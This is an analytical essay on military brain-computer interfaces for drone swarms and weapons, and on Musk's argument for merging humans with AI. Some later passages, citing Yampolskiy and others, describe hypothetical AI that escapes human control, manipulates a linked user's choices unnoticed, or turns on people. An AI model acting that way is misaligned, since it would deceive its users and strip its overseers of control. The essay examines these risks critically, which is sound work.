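University researchers have used brain signals to control small swarms of drones. With support from DARPA, Panagiotis Artemiadis of Arizona State University set out to learn how a person's brain takes in information about a group of machines, and to extract commands for the group from brain signals, Fortune (2017) reported. In his lab's demonstrations, a person wearing an EEG cap controlled up to four small drones by thinking, for example, about the group spreading out or drawing together. The person chose the shape of the group, and software worked out where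 each drone should fly.

DARPA's OFFSET program tested much larger swarms without brain signals. It developed swarms of air and ground robots to help infantry in cities, and held its last field experiment at Fort Campbell in late 2021. There, one operator on a team led by Raytheon directed 130 real robots and 30 simulated ones. The operator wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the area, and gave orders with hand controllers.

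The operator gave the swarm tasks, such as surrounding a building or searching a street, but did not steer the robots. Software picked the robots for each task, planned their routes and kept them from colliding. Julie Adams of Oregon State University, who worked on the trials, compared the operator's job to that of a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

Suppose a commander wants to send each of 100 drones to one of 16 places on a map. Each assignment takes 4 bits, so the whole order takes 400. Sending it would take 51 seconds at the EEG record of 7.9 bits a second, and nearly ten minutes with the four-command system. If the commander instead picks one of 16 plays and one of 16 places for the whole swarm, the order takes 8 bits. The four-command system could send that in 12 seconds, and a person could say it in less than one. Better software reduces the information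 in the order fiftyfold, while switching from the four-command system to the record-setting one speeds up transmission about elevenfold.

Adams and her colleagues used body sensors to estimate the workload of operators in the OFFSET trials and found that it often crossed the threshold for overload, though usually for only a few minutes. Much of the strain probably came from watching so many robots, noticing what had gone wrong and deciding what to do about it. Operators would still have to do all of that work if a brain link replaced the hand controller.

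The plays reduce the operator's authority. When the operator orders a search, software decides which robot enters which doorway, and the operator may not learn of that choice until afterward. This is acceptable for robots that only look. If they could also shoot, the operator would have to either set limits on targets and places before calling the play or approve each shot. Approving each shot would bring back the delay that the software had removed.

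## Whether a command read from the brain is still the person's decision

An operator who calls a play for a swarm chooses the play and leaves the details to software. With a brain link, it can be unclear whether the operator made even that choice, because the link saves time by acting before the operator's hand does. The earlier the link reads the signal, the more time it saves, but the less of the operator's thinking the signal contains. A link that waits until a finger is moving saves very little time, while one that acts at the first sign of preparation might save a second but may act before the operator has decided anything.

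The best-known evidence on this timing comes from an experiment the physiologist Benjamin Libet reported in 1983. People watched a dot sweep around a clock face, flexed a wrist whenever they felt like it, and noted where the dot was when they first became aware of intending to move. According to *Brave New World* (White 2008), a law journal article about brain-controlled weapons, brain activity began nearly 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported deciding only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet suggested that people could still veto the movement in the last tenth of a second or so before the brain sent the order to the muscles.

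### A duel with a computer

In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues in Berlin tested whether people can cancel a movement after the readiness potential has started. Blankertz and colleagues, who include Schultze-Kraft, describe the experiment as a "duel" between a person and a computer. Ten people each watched a light on a screen and could press a floor button with one foot whenever they liked after about two seconds. They won a point for pressing while the light was green and lost one for pressing after the computer had turned it red.

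In the first stage, the computer turned the light red at random moments, and the researchers used the EEG recordings to train software to predict button presses. In the two later stages, the software analyzed the EEG live and turned the light red when it detected a readiness potential. *Free Will and Neuroscience* points out that the software could predict whether and when a person would move, but not what the person would do. This hardly mattered with only one button, but an officer with 40 tracks on the screen would need a link that could also identify which track the order was for.

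People pressed the button before the light turned red in about two-thirds of the trials in the first stage, but in only about one-third once the computer was predicting their movements. In roughly 20 percent of the later trials, they pressed it after the light turned red. In another 15 percent, sensors showed that their calf muscles had started to work, but they stopped before the button went down. In the remaining trials, the light turned red and the foot never moved.

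Those last trials are hard to interpret because the person may have canceled a movement or the software may have raised a false alarm. The researchers had two reasons to think some were real cancellations. The EEG showed a second sign of preparation, a weakening of certain brain rhythms, which did not appear when the light had changed at random. The computer had also recorded its predictions in 40 percent of trials without changing the light, and many of those predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the foot moved. When the light did turn red that early, people almost never moved.

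People could cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun, until a point of no return about 200 milliseconds before the muscles became active. *Probing for Intentions* cites a different method that put this point at about 130 milliseconds. After that point, people could still sometimes stop partway through the movement. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* reports that a movement can halt even after the muscles have become active, as long as the force has not crossed a threshold. A neural link that sends the command before the hand moves removes this extra chance to stop, which an officer pressing an ordinary button has.

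| When the link fires | Lead over the muscles | What the person loses |
|---|---|---|
| The readiness potential starts | 1,000 ms or more | Time to decide, and any chance to cancel |
| Just before the point of no return | About 200 ms | The last chance to cancel before moving |
| Just after the point of no return | Less than 200 ms | The chance to stop a movement partway |
| The button goes down | None | Nothing |

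A designer might try to make the system fire only after the point of no return, when the person would have started to move anyway. Blankertz and colleagues expect that point to vary from one movement to the next, and say it may be impossible to tell in a single case whether it has passed. They warn that acting on early signals may trigger premature intentions and removes the chance of a last-moment veto. They conclude that "no critical actions should be triggered in this way."

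The experiment was small, and its red light was about the simplest possible signal to stop. An officer who has to recognize a friendly aircraft needs more time to cancel than someone who sees a light turn red. With a weapon, the last chance to cancel probably comes more than 200 milliseconds before the movement.

### What the readiness potential shows

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the readiness potential is part of a decision. Critics object that nothing depended on when Libet's volunteers flexed their wrists, so his experiment may reveal little about choices that matter. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments by Uri Maoz, Liad Mudrik and others suggesting that the potential precedes arbitrary choices but not more deliberate ones. If the same is true of officers deciding whether to fire, a link that waited for a readiness potential would miss the shots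 they had considered carefully.

Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2012. Brain activity drifts up and down at random, and a person with no reason to move at any particular moment tends to move when the drift crosses a threshold. When researchers line up many recordings by the time of the movement and average them, the drift looks like a steady buildup. If Schurger is right, the start of the buildup does not mark a decision, and a weapon triggered by it would sometimes fire on a fluctuation that was about to fade.

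This dispute somewhat strengthens the case for brain links. If serious decisions do not begin with an unconscious buildup, Libet's results give no reason to think that officers don't control them. An officer who weighs an attack for a minute and then deliberately imagines pressing a button has decided before the link has anything to read. That officer would need the veto only if something changed in the last fraction of a second.

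### Responsibility for a wrongful killing

In *Merging man and machine*, Koecke (2025) borrows an example from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. A man without a uniform fires a rifle near an army platoon. He looks like an enemy fighter, but he has just killed a wolf that took one of his goats. Suppose a soldier controlling an armed ground vehicle through a brain link sees the man, and the vehicle's gun kills him.

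Anna Gielas, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, wrote on the ICRC's law and policy blog in August 2025 that a killing through a brain link might come from the soldier's intention, a malfunction in the device or an error in the decoder, the software that interprets the brain signals. Missiles contain complex software too, but it does not have to infer the user's intention. With a brain link, investigators would also have to consider whether the decoder had correctly detected preparation for a shot the soldier had not decided to take.

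| What happened | What might reveal it | Who might be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The soldier decided to fire | The soldier's account and the minutes before the shot | The soldier |
| The soldier was preparing but had not decided | Possibly nothing, since the signals may look the same | Whoever set the link to fire so early |
| The decoder misread the signal | Running the recording through the decoder again | The designers, or commanders who knew the error rate |
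| The device malfunctioned | Tests of the hardware | The manufacturer or the maintenance crew |

White explains that under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, willful killing is a war crime if the accused killed someone they knew the Geneva Conventions protected. The prosecutor generally has to prove a voluntary act and a guilty state of mind, normally intent and knowledge, though other war crimes tribunals have also accepted recklessness well beyond ordinary carelessness. The United States has not joined the court, but its War Crimes Act covers grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions.

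A soldier who honestly believed the man was a fighter would probably not be guilty of willful killing even with an ordinary trigger. The link makes a difference when the soldier knew or suspected that the man was a civilian and the gun fired anyway. Pulling a trigger is strong evidence of a decision, but a soldier using a link can say that the thought of firing came up and they were about to reject it.

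Courts may then have to settle why the law requires an act. White gives two traditional reasons: nobody could prove what an accused person was thinking, and it is unfair to punish people for bad thoughts they never act on. A brain link that records its user weakens the first reason but not the second. A soldier who imagines shooting a civilian and then dismisses the idea has done nothing wrong, unless a machine has already acted on it.

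### Firing before awareness

The legal problem is worse if the weapon responds to a signal the soldier was unaware of. Koecke compares two ways of controlling the armed vehicle. In Mode A, the soldier finds a target and then imagines pressing a button. In Mode B, the gun fires as soon as the soldier's brain responds to a target in a rapid stream of images, as in a P300 system wired to a trigger. Koecke considers Mode A lawful because the soldier, like any other, can hesitate and look around before firing, but considers Mode B unlawful from the start.

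One possible defense of Mode B relies on testing. Soldiers would fight simulated battles and then review each shot without time pressure, and the military would approve the weapon if their quick responses nearly always matched their considered judgments. Koecke answers that the duty to spare civilians continues after testing. An obvious precaution is to let the same soldier decide consciously, as in Mode A. An autonomous weapon might distinguish targets better than a person does, but Mode B can at best equal the same soldier using Mode A.

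Koecke also rejects the argument that faster combat makes Mode B necessary, because a ban would bind both sides, so neither would fall behind, and because an army cannot use a pace it helped create as an excuse for joining in. The first reason seems weak, since an enemy could ignore the ban or use fully autonomous weapons instead. The precaution argument is better because it holds even if the enemy is faster, although a commander could dispute whether waiting for a conscious decision was feasible in a particular attack.

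Koecke assumes that the brain responds before the person is aware of the target, though the image-search experiments gave only weak evidence for this. The conclusion does not depend on that assumption, because a soldier who becomes aware of the target as the gun fires still has no time to cancel.

White doubts that a prosecutor could prove either a voluntary act or a guilty mind when a weapon fires this way. But an earlier act may matter. A driver who knows they are prone to blackouts can be guilty of a crime for getting behind the wheel. Similarly, a soldier who switches on a link, knowing it fires before they can think, has made a conscious choice. That might establish recklessness, but not an intention to kill the man with the goats.

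The legal scholar Stephen Morse doubts that brain research changes criminal responsibility much. "Brains do not commit crimes; people commit crimes," Morse wrote, in a passage White quotes. Morse also observed that courts almost never have brain evidence from the moment of the crime. White answers that a brain-controlled weapon would probably produce such evidence.

White worries that countries might even develop such weapons because nobody could be convicted for using them. White proposes extending the responsibility of commanders to those who approve a weapon that creates an unreasonable risk of war crimes, and warning its engineers that they could be liable too. A British military court set a precedent for prosecuting suppliers after the Second World War, when it convicted men who had sold Zyklon B gas knowing that the buyers were using it to kill people. The designer of a decoder would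 know only that it makes a certain number of mistakes, which is a much weaker basis for guilt. A commander who connected a gun to a link that gives two false alarms an hour would be easier to hold responsible.

### Links that write to the brain

A two-way link could affect the decision itself. Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, imagine an AI system that scans what a soldier's eyes take in and sends a warning straight to the brain when it detects a threat. The soldier might turn and fire by instinct, as if a comrade had shouted that there was an enemy to the left. A soldier knows when a warning comes from a comrade and can doubt it, but Lubell and Al-Khateeb fear that people may find it hard to tell the AI's input from their own perceptions and thoughts.

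People normally think of a weapon as a tool for carrying out someone's intention, but here the weapon would help form that intention. The soldier would still be in the loop, since nothing would happen without a human decision, but that decision might amount to following the AI's instructions. Lubell and Al-Khateeb call for research on whether people can recognize input from the AI, and for training to help them do so.

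In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Enemark applies the same worry to fighter pilots who supervise armed drones flying alongside them. The US Air Force envisages up to five drones per jet. Enemark grants that a brain link might let a pilot step in sooner to save civilians from an AI error. But if the drones' AI sent data directly into the pilot's brain, the pilot might come to feel at one with the AI, and the idea of overriding it would stop making sense. Enemark concludes that air forces should avoid such links and keep using drones that pilots can control without them.

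In *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, Kamienski worries about devices that monitor the brain and stimulate it to correct stress or tiredness. Kamienski compares them to autocorrect, which sometimes changes what a person meant before the person notices. Some patients with deep-brain stimulators have reported feeling "like a machine." Kamienski also cites an experiment in which people followed incorrect AI advice nearly 80 percent of the time.

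Nobody has shown that a link can merge a pilot's thoughts with an AI's. Current stimulation can produce a spot of light or a feeling of touch, which a pilot would easily recognize as a signal. The finding on bad advice is more immediately worrying, because the people in that experiment went along with the AI without a brain implant. A two-way link might make this tendency worse than a screen does by leaving less time for doubt.

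Systems that predict what a commander wants carry a similar risk without sending anything into the brain. Suppose a swarm starts to turn toward a building because software, perhaps a digital twin, predicts that the commander will order a search there. The commander then has to decide whether to call the drones back. Letting them continue is easier, and the software may record the commander's silence as agreement and predict the same order more confidently next time. After enough rounds, the commander's past approvals would partly reflect the software's suggestions.

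Prediction from brain activity is also unreliable. White cites a 2007 study in which a computer correctly predicted people's choices 71 percent of the time. A weapon that acted on such predictions would go against the person's choice in nearly three cases out of ten. Trainers could check whether a commander is still deciding independently by occasionally inserting a wrong prediction in an exercise and recording whether the commander catches it.

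### Asking for confirmation

The simplest way to restore the person's decision is to have the link propose an action and wait for conscious confirmation. In the braking experiment, brain and muscle signals saved about 0.13 seconds. If a link detected an officer's intention to fire that much earlier but then required a new button press, which takes about a quarter of a second, the gun would fire 0.12 seconds later than with a button alone. If the system counted the press already under way as confirmation, the gun would fire at the same moment as with an ordinary button. Even if the link saved half a second, confirmation would use up half the gain.

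A better compromise is to let the early signal start only actions that are easy to undo. Blankertz and colleagues suggest that a car could respond to a driver's brain signals by tightening the seat belts. On the frigate, the gun could begin turning toward the target and then wait for the officer to fire by hand. The officer could still cancel, and the gun would only have turned unnecessarily. This saves time only when the gun is not already pointing the right way.

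An early signal might also be safe to use for holding fire, at least in an attack that can wait. If the link mistook a passing doubt for a decision to stop, the officer can order the attack to resume. The same design would be dangerous on the frigate, because a mistaken pause during a missile attack could be fatal.

### Monitoring, error signals and records

Gielas sees more promise in neural interfaces that carry no commands. A passive BCI could detect that one soldier was overloaded and pass the decision to another under less stress. This would protect human judgment instead of trying to speed it up. But it requires a spare officer who understands the situation, and in a mass raid everyone in the room may be overloaded at once.

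Some designs would hand the decision to a machine instead. Enemark reports that helmet sensors for pilots of the Tempest, a fighter that Britain is developing with Italy and Japan, would monitor brain signals so that AI could take over if the pilot was overwhelmed or unconscious. This is sensible for keeping the aircraft in the air, but if AI also took over the weapons, it would remove human authority in the most difficult moments, which is when a brain link should preserve it, according to the military argument.

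The brain also produces a response, called an error-related potential, when a person sees a machine make a mistake. Gielas describes early experiments that used this response to correct robots and to train them through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from feedback on its actions. An officer supervising a swarm could in principle correct a drone that took a wrong turn without giving an explicit order. But the signal comes after the mistake, so it would be too late to stop a mistaken shot. It also depends on the officer noticing the mistake. The Patriot crews in 2003 believed they were looking at missiles, so their brains would not have produced the signal.

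Gielas suggests that brain recordings, kept as logs of stress and mental workload, might later provide evidence of whether an act was deliberate, informed and voluntary. Such logs might show that a soldier was exhausted when the gun fired, but they are much less likely to show what the soldier intended. In the Berlin duel, which used only one button and one light, the researchers could not say for certain whether a particular trial without movement was a cancellation or a false alarm. A battlefield recording would be harder to interpret.

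A soldier might also refuse to hand the recordings over. White notes that the Rome Statute protects defendants from having to testify against themselves or confess guilt, and thinks this probably covers brain data. American courts could decide differently, because the Supreme Court has allowed prosecutors to use a blood sample police obtained against a driver's wishes. If soldiers can withhold their recordings, the recordings will mainly help soldiers whose innocence they support.

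Commanders who receive live data from soldiers' brains would take on new duties too. Lubell and Al-Khateeb explain that commanders can be liable for some war crimes they "should have known" about, and signs of an impending crime in the data might count as a warning. If a commander could also stimulate a soldier's brain or release hormones through an implant, doing so might amount to a direct order. The soldier would then be less to blame, because the law normally punishes people only for acts they control.

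### Consent, privacy and surrender

Continuous monitoring would give the military access to soldiers' emotions and mental states. Gielas warns of unauthorized surveillance and coercion, and calls for careful consent procedures and legal safeguards. Consent is difficult in an organization where people must follow orders, and Enemark notes that military volunteers in enhancement research may not be free to refuse or withdraw. Kamienski adds that even a willing soldier cannot really understand how a device is influencing their brain from moment to moment. A removable cap that only monitors workload raises fewer of these problems than an implant that stimulates the brain.

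Soldiers with implants could also lose the legal protection given to those who surrender. A rifleman can lay down a rifle, but a captured pilot with an implant might still be able to call in a drone strike. Enemark fears that the enemy would kill such pilots or remove their implants by force, and might treat every captured pilot as a suspect. Lubell and Al-Khateeb propose an off switch that the soldier controls and a way for captors to check that the device has stopped transmitting. They admit that the check would be hard to arrange without giving away military secrets.

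### Proposed limits

Gielas writes that a worldwide ban on military BCIs looks disproportionate, because it could delay treatments for patients. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a narrower model, since it outlawed one use of lasers without banning the technology. Governments could similarly ban especially risky devices, such as implants, or the use of BCIs to control weapons directly.

Banning implants would protect soldiers from surgery and from some of the dangers of capture, but it would not stop a weapon from firing too early, because an EEG cap can also detect a readiness potential or a P300. A ban on direct control of weapons would prevent this, but it would also rule out Koecke's Mode A, in which the soldier decides consciously. A rule could instead forbid any weapon to fire on a brain signal before its user has had a chance to cancel. That fits the Berlin results best, but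 like other software limits, it would be hard to verify.

Countries could also act on their own. Gielas suggests that governments make funding for military BCIs depend on rigorous trials, and that oversight boards certify devices that demonstrably reduce harm to civilians. Developers of certified devices might get faster approval or easier export. No such boards exist yet, but militaries already use legal reviews and independent testing for other weapons. Another proposal would have patent offices alert regulators to dangerous applications, although patent examiners would need expertise in security and ethics they now lack.

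Mantellassi and Madziwa discuss export controls and the talks on autonomous weapons as ways for governments to address neurotechnology. Export controls can slow the spread of a device but do not restrict how its owner uses it. The autonomous weapons talks are a more natural place to settle what counts as a human decision. If the text from those talks requires only human judgment and control, a government could claim that a gun triggered by a soldier's P300 complies, because a human brain responded to every target.

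## How the military argument compares with the argument for merging with AI

A gun triggered by a soldier's P300 brain signal has a human brain in its circuit, but that does not put the soldier in control. The same doubt applies to the merger argument, which is about AI in general. Its best-known supporter is Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, two years before DARPA announced N3.

### Musk's case for Neuralink

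Musk explained his reasoning in 2017, in interviews for Tim Urban's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, published on the blog Wait But Why. He expected AI to surpass human intelligence "by a lot," after which a small group might monopolize it or the AI might go rogue. Musk thought people would be safer if they were closely joined to the AI, and that bandwidth limited how closely they could join it. Someone typing on a phone moves "two thumbs very slowly," and he thought an AI would act without people if communicating with them was too slow. He said that the more separate the AI is, the more likely it is to turn on us.

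With a fast enough implant, AI would become a third layer of the mind. It would work with the cortex, which reasons and plans, much as the cortex works with the limbic system, which produces urges such as hunger. Urban explains that a person would say "I got it" when the AI solved a problem, just as people say "I'm hungry" when the urge to eat comes from the limbic system. Musk thought people who did not merge might end up like house cats, and he called that a good outcome.

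In August 2024 Musk said that a person communicates less than one bit a second, averaged over a day, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He said that dealing with a human would be "like talking to a tree" for an AI that exchanges trillions of bits a second. He reached his figure by reasoning that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces that many tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day. The figure is about right, although a token usually carries more than one bit. Someone who speaks 15,000 words a day, at six bits a word, conveys just over one bit a second.

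But for much of that day the person is asleep, is listening or has nothing to say. The average reflects how much people choose to communicate, so it is poor evidence of whether their hands and mouths limit how fast they can communicate.

Musk instead used a peak rate of about 100 bits a second when he spoke to Chinese state television in September 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a report from a Chinese business newspaper. That is about ten times Zheng and Meister's estimate for human behavior. Musk added that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve alignment between people and machines, and that the slow exchange is a problem even if AI is friendly. He conceded that present devices are very far from the rate he wants, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), a user-posted report on a Chinese news site.

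Neuralink's first patient reached 8 bits a second. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) compares this with about 10 for an ordinary mouse, though most pointing tests give a lower figure for a mouse. In 2024 Musk thought implants might reach a million bits a second within five years, 125,000 times the patient's rate.

Even a very large gain in bandwidth would leave people far behind computers. Musk guessed in 2024 that implants could raise human output by three to six orders of magnitude, perhaps more. Six would turn his figure of 100 bits a second into 100 million, still 10,000 times slower than a trillion bits a second. Urban pointed out in 2017 that people would also still think much more slowly than computers. Musk replied that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct." He later told Fridman that Neuralink might help with AI safety but was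 not a panacea.

His other promises vary in strength. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that humans must merge with machines to overcome AI's "existential threat." *Wiring the Brain for AI* quotes him as saying that people would fall behind even a benign AI, and that an implant would give them "the option to go along for the ride," which is much less than staying in control.

### What exists in 2026

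Other technology leaders now share the goal. In January, *OpenAI backs Sam Altman’s brain-computer interface startup Merge Labs* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had invested in the brain-interface company, which is also backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Merge Labs describes its work as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence."

The devices themselves are much more modest. In *The Merge*, Vance describes Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, as the closest thing we have to a cyborg. Arbaugh is paralyzed from the neck down and used to tap a screen with a stick held in his mouth. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull so that a robot could sew threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, and he can now move a cursor by thinking. The implant has restored lost abilities, but it works as a pointing device, and he still uses any AI through a screen.

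IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* reports that Neuralink had 21 trial participants by January 2026 and that healthy people could get its implants by 2030. In 2017 Musk expected people without disabilities to be able to use the technology between 2025 and 2027, depending on regulators.

### A defender and a critic

*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) defends the idea more carefully. It considers boosting human intelligence against advancing AI with brain interfaces or brain organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Either could replace part of the brain or add to it. The paper favors adding because the skull leaves little room for replacements, while an add-on is less bound by the brain's limits and can grow as AI improves.

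That answers the objection that a brain is too small to keep up, but it strengthens the objection that the human would lose control. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy accepts in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that adding narrow AI abilities to people may help at first, but argues that as the AI improves and the brain stays the same, the human becomes "nothing but a bottleneck." He expects the combined system to end up removing the human from control, either openly or in effect. It is hard to see what would keep a brain in charge of an add-on that did a thousand times as much thinking.

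Musk's best answer is that humans could remain the "source of will." He points out that the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system, yet much of its activity serves the limbic system. AI might serve people in the same way.

This is a reasonable reply to Yampolskiy, but it weakens Musk's own case for bandwidth. If a simple part of the brain can set goals for a much smarter one, then a controller does not have to match the thinking of what it controls. People might direct AI without an implant by giving it good goals in advance, much as a captain writes an order for a ship's gun. The comparison is also incomplete, because the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and survive or die together, while an AI need not depend on its user in that way.

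### The two arguments side by side

| Premise | Military argument | Merger argument |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outpace people | In some kinds of combat, by seconds or less | In intelligence generally |
| Control requires keeping pace | An officer must be able to act before the weapon does | People must communicate fast enough for AI to stay part of them |
| The interface is the bottleneck | Orders take too long to leave the officer's head | Speech and typing are too slow for AI to wait for |
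| Technology can widen it | A wearable device saves part of a second | Implants raise human output a thousandfold or more |
| The human still rules after the link | A commander gives the order and answers for it | AI carries out a human will |
| Rivals make refusal costly | An enemy that does not wait for people wins | People without implants fall behind |

The gap in the first row is a different kind of problem in each argument. An officer who has one second to judge a missile could probably judge it well in a minute, but more time may not help someone dealing with a far greater intelligence. A faster link can reduce a delay, but it does not by itself improve anyone's understanding. A beginner at chess who gets an extra hour per move will still lose to a grandmaster, and so will a beginner who can move the pieces by thought.

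The two arguments also involve different relationships between the person and the machine. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, distinguish tools, such as a calculator that does the sum for you, from enhancements, which change what you yourself can do. DARPA's removable headset was meant to be a tool. Musk wants the AI layer to feel like part of the person, and Urban explains that disagreeing with it would feel like thinking.

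An officer can take off the headset and review the machine's advice from the outside, but a merged person could not. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) warns that an AI model connected to the brain, and built to maximize something like speed or engagement, might learn to nudge its user's moods and choices. The user might not notice, or might invent reasons for a choice the model had influenced. Changing a mood is already possible, since DARPA reports that implanted electrodes have relieved otherwise untreatable depression. Steering someone's choices unnoticed would be a much bigger step, but if an AI managed it, that person could feel certain of being in charge when they were not.

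The military argument assumes that the officer's own weapons follow commands and that the enemy is human, whereas in the merger argument the opponent may be the machine at the other end of the link. If the frigate's gun did not respond to its stop button, a faster stop signal would be useless. If the gun also had aims of its own, a two-way link would give it a route into the officer's brain. Musk would reply that a tightly joined AI would not have separate aims, but he needs to prove that.

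Military users also belong to a chain of command. A senior officer can order a crew to take off its headsets, and a court can ask who approved them. Musk imagines billions of people joined to AI and making decisions about the future collectively. Urban defends this as a system of checks and balances, arguing that one Superman can do less harm if everyone else is Superman too. That might protect people from a single tyrant, but the plan has no obvious equivalent of a commander who must answer for what a neural link does.

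Soldiers would find it hardest to refuse a neural interface. Erler and Müller note that soldiers must follow orders, and think pressure to accept implants is less of a concern for civilians in the foreseeable future. Some civilians already expect to need them, however. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligent AI, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or something similar can augment the children's intelligence.

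In both arguments, the most dangerous rival may be a machine that operates without a human. A weapon that needs approval from an officer with a neural interface is still slower than a fully autonomous one, and an AI that needs input from a linked person would have the same disadvantage. Musk told Urban that he did not want superintelligence to get too far ahead of a merged interface. If implants take longer to develop than AI, the only way to prevent that is to slow AI down. His plan may therefore depend on the same kind of restraint that others propose for weapons.

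### A first step toward merging, or ordinary engineering

The military argument can reasonably be treated as a concrete, funded version of the merger argument. Proponents of both say that machines outpace people, that the interface is to blame, and that a better one will keep humans in charge. DARPA spent over $100 million on N3 alone. Some military writers make the connection themselves, including one who cited Musk in *Proceedings*.

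The two arguments also rely on similar hardware. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the futurist joined Subsense, a California startup, as an adviser in September 2026. Kurzweil sees phones and other external devices as a barrier between people and the power of AI, and wants to merge the smartphone with the brain. Subsense plans to send tiny particles into the brain through the nose, then use magnetic coils in a cap to read from neurons and stimulate them. Battelle's N3 design also used particles and magnetic fields, but put the particles into the bloodstream. Subsense is still experimenting on mice and has shown only a mock-up of the cap. If either design worked, the same kind of headset could serve a drone commander or someone who wanted to merge with AI.

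Erler and Müller's definitions also support this reading. They describe controlling a device by thought as a "supernormal" capacity, so even a removable headset would arguably be an enhancement while the officer wore it.

The military argument can also be read as ordinary control engineering, described in language similar to that of the argument for merging with AI. Engineers have long tried to shorten the delay between an operator and a machine. Designers of fighter aircraft put weapon switches on the stick and throttle so that pilots would not have to reach for them, without describing this as merging the pilot with the aircraft. On this reading, a neural link that stops a gun a tenth of a second sooner would be another such improvement.

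The military argument and the argument for merging with AI share several premises, but a person can accept either and reject the other without contradiction because each responds to a different main fear. Navies would want a quick way to stop an automatic gun even if AI never became smarter than people, and Musk would still worry about superintelligence if every war ended.

Whether a neural interface is better described as a control or a merger with AI depends on the device. A headset that can only send "stop" is only a control. A two-way link through which AI interprets the battle, suggests an order and detects the commander's agreement is much closer to the merger Musk describes, even if the commander takes it off at the end of the day.

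### What military tests can reach

The military argument makes some of the shared premises testable because it applies them to particular tasks with measurable results. Musk also made a testable prediction when he told Fridman that within a year or two, someone with a Neuralink implant would beat a professional video gamer because of faster reactions. That period ended in August 2026, and no such result appears to be public. Such a match would be a fair test of whether the interface is the bottleneck. The military evidence suggests that the advantage would be small, since brain and muscle signals saved drivers about 0.13 seconds.

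A test of bandwidth has to count how much a person selects and confirms. Jiang separates this amount from the number of signals a device can record and the number of brain states software can tell apart, and the three can differ widely. For example, software may detect a word that someone is reading silently or deliberately holding back, which the person doesn't want to say. A military trial could count only the orders that officers confirmed as their own. If devices with many more electrodes did not increase that number, that would weaken both arguments' claim that technology can widen the bottleneck. Jiang notes that richer recordings can make even a slow command more reliable, so the extra electrodes might still be worthwhile.

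The measurements so far do little to support the argument for merging with AI. People who used EEG to pick marked targets conveyed information more slowly than an ordinary speaker does, and in most of the military decisions that went wrong, people lacked information rather than a faster way to respond. Musk could answer that an order to a weapon needs very few bits, while working with a superintelligent AI would need many more. That may be true, but then even a successful military link would be weak evidence for his plan.

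Military trials can also test, up to a point, whether the human is still in control. Trainers can include wrong suggestions in an exercise to see whether the commander rejects them, but this works only if the trainers know which suggestions are wrong. If an AI understood the situation far better than they did, they could not reliably judge the commander's decisions.

Military trials are even less able to test two other premises of the merger argument. A trial with an obedient drone cannot show whether a separate superintelligence would turn against people, or whether merging with it would prevent that. A trial with a few crews under one commander cannot show whether billions of people, each linked to a powerful AI, would keep one another in check.
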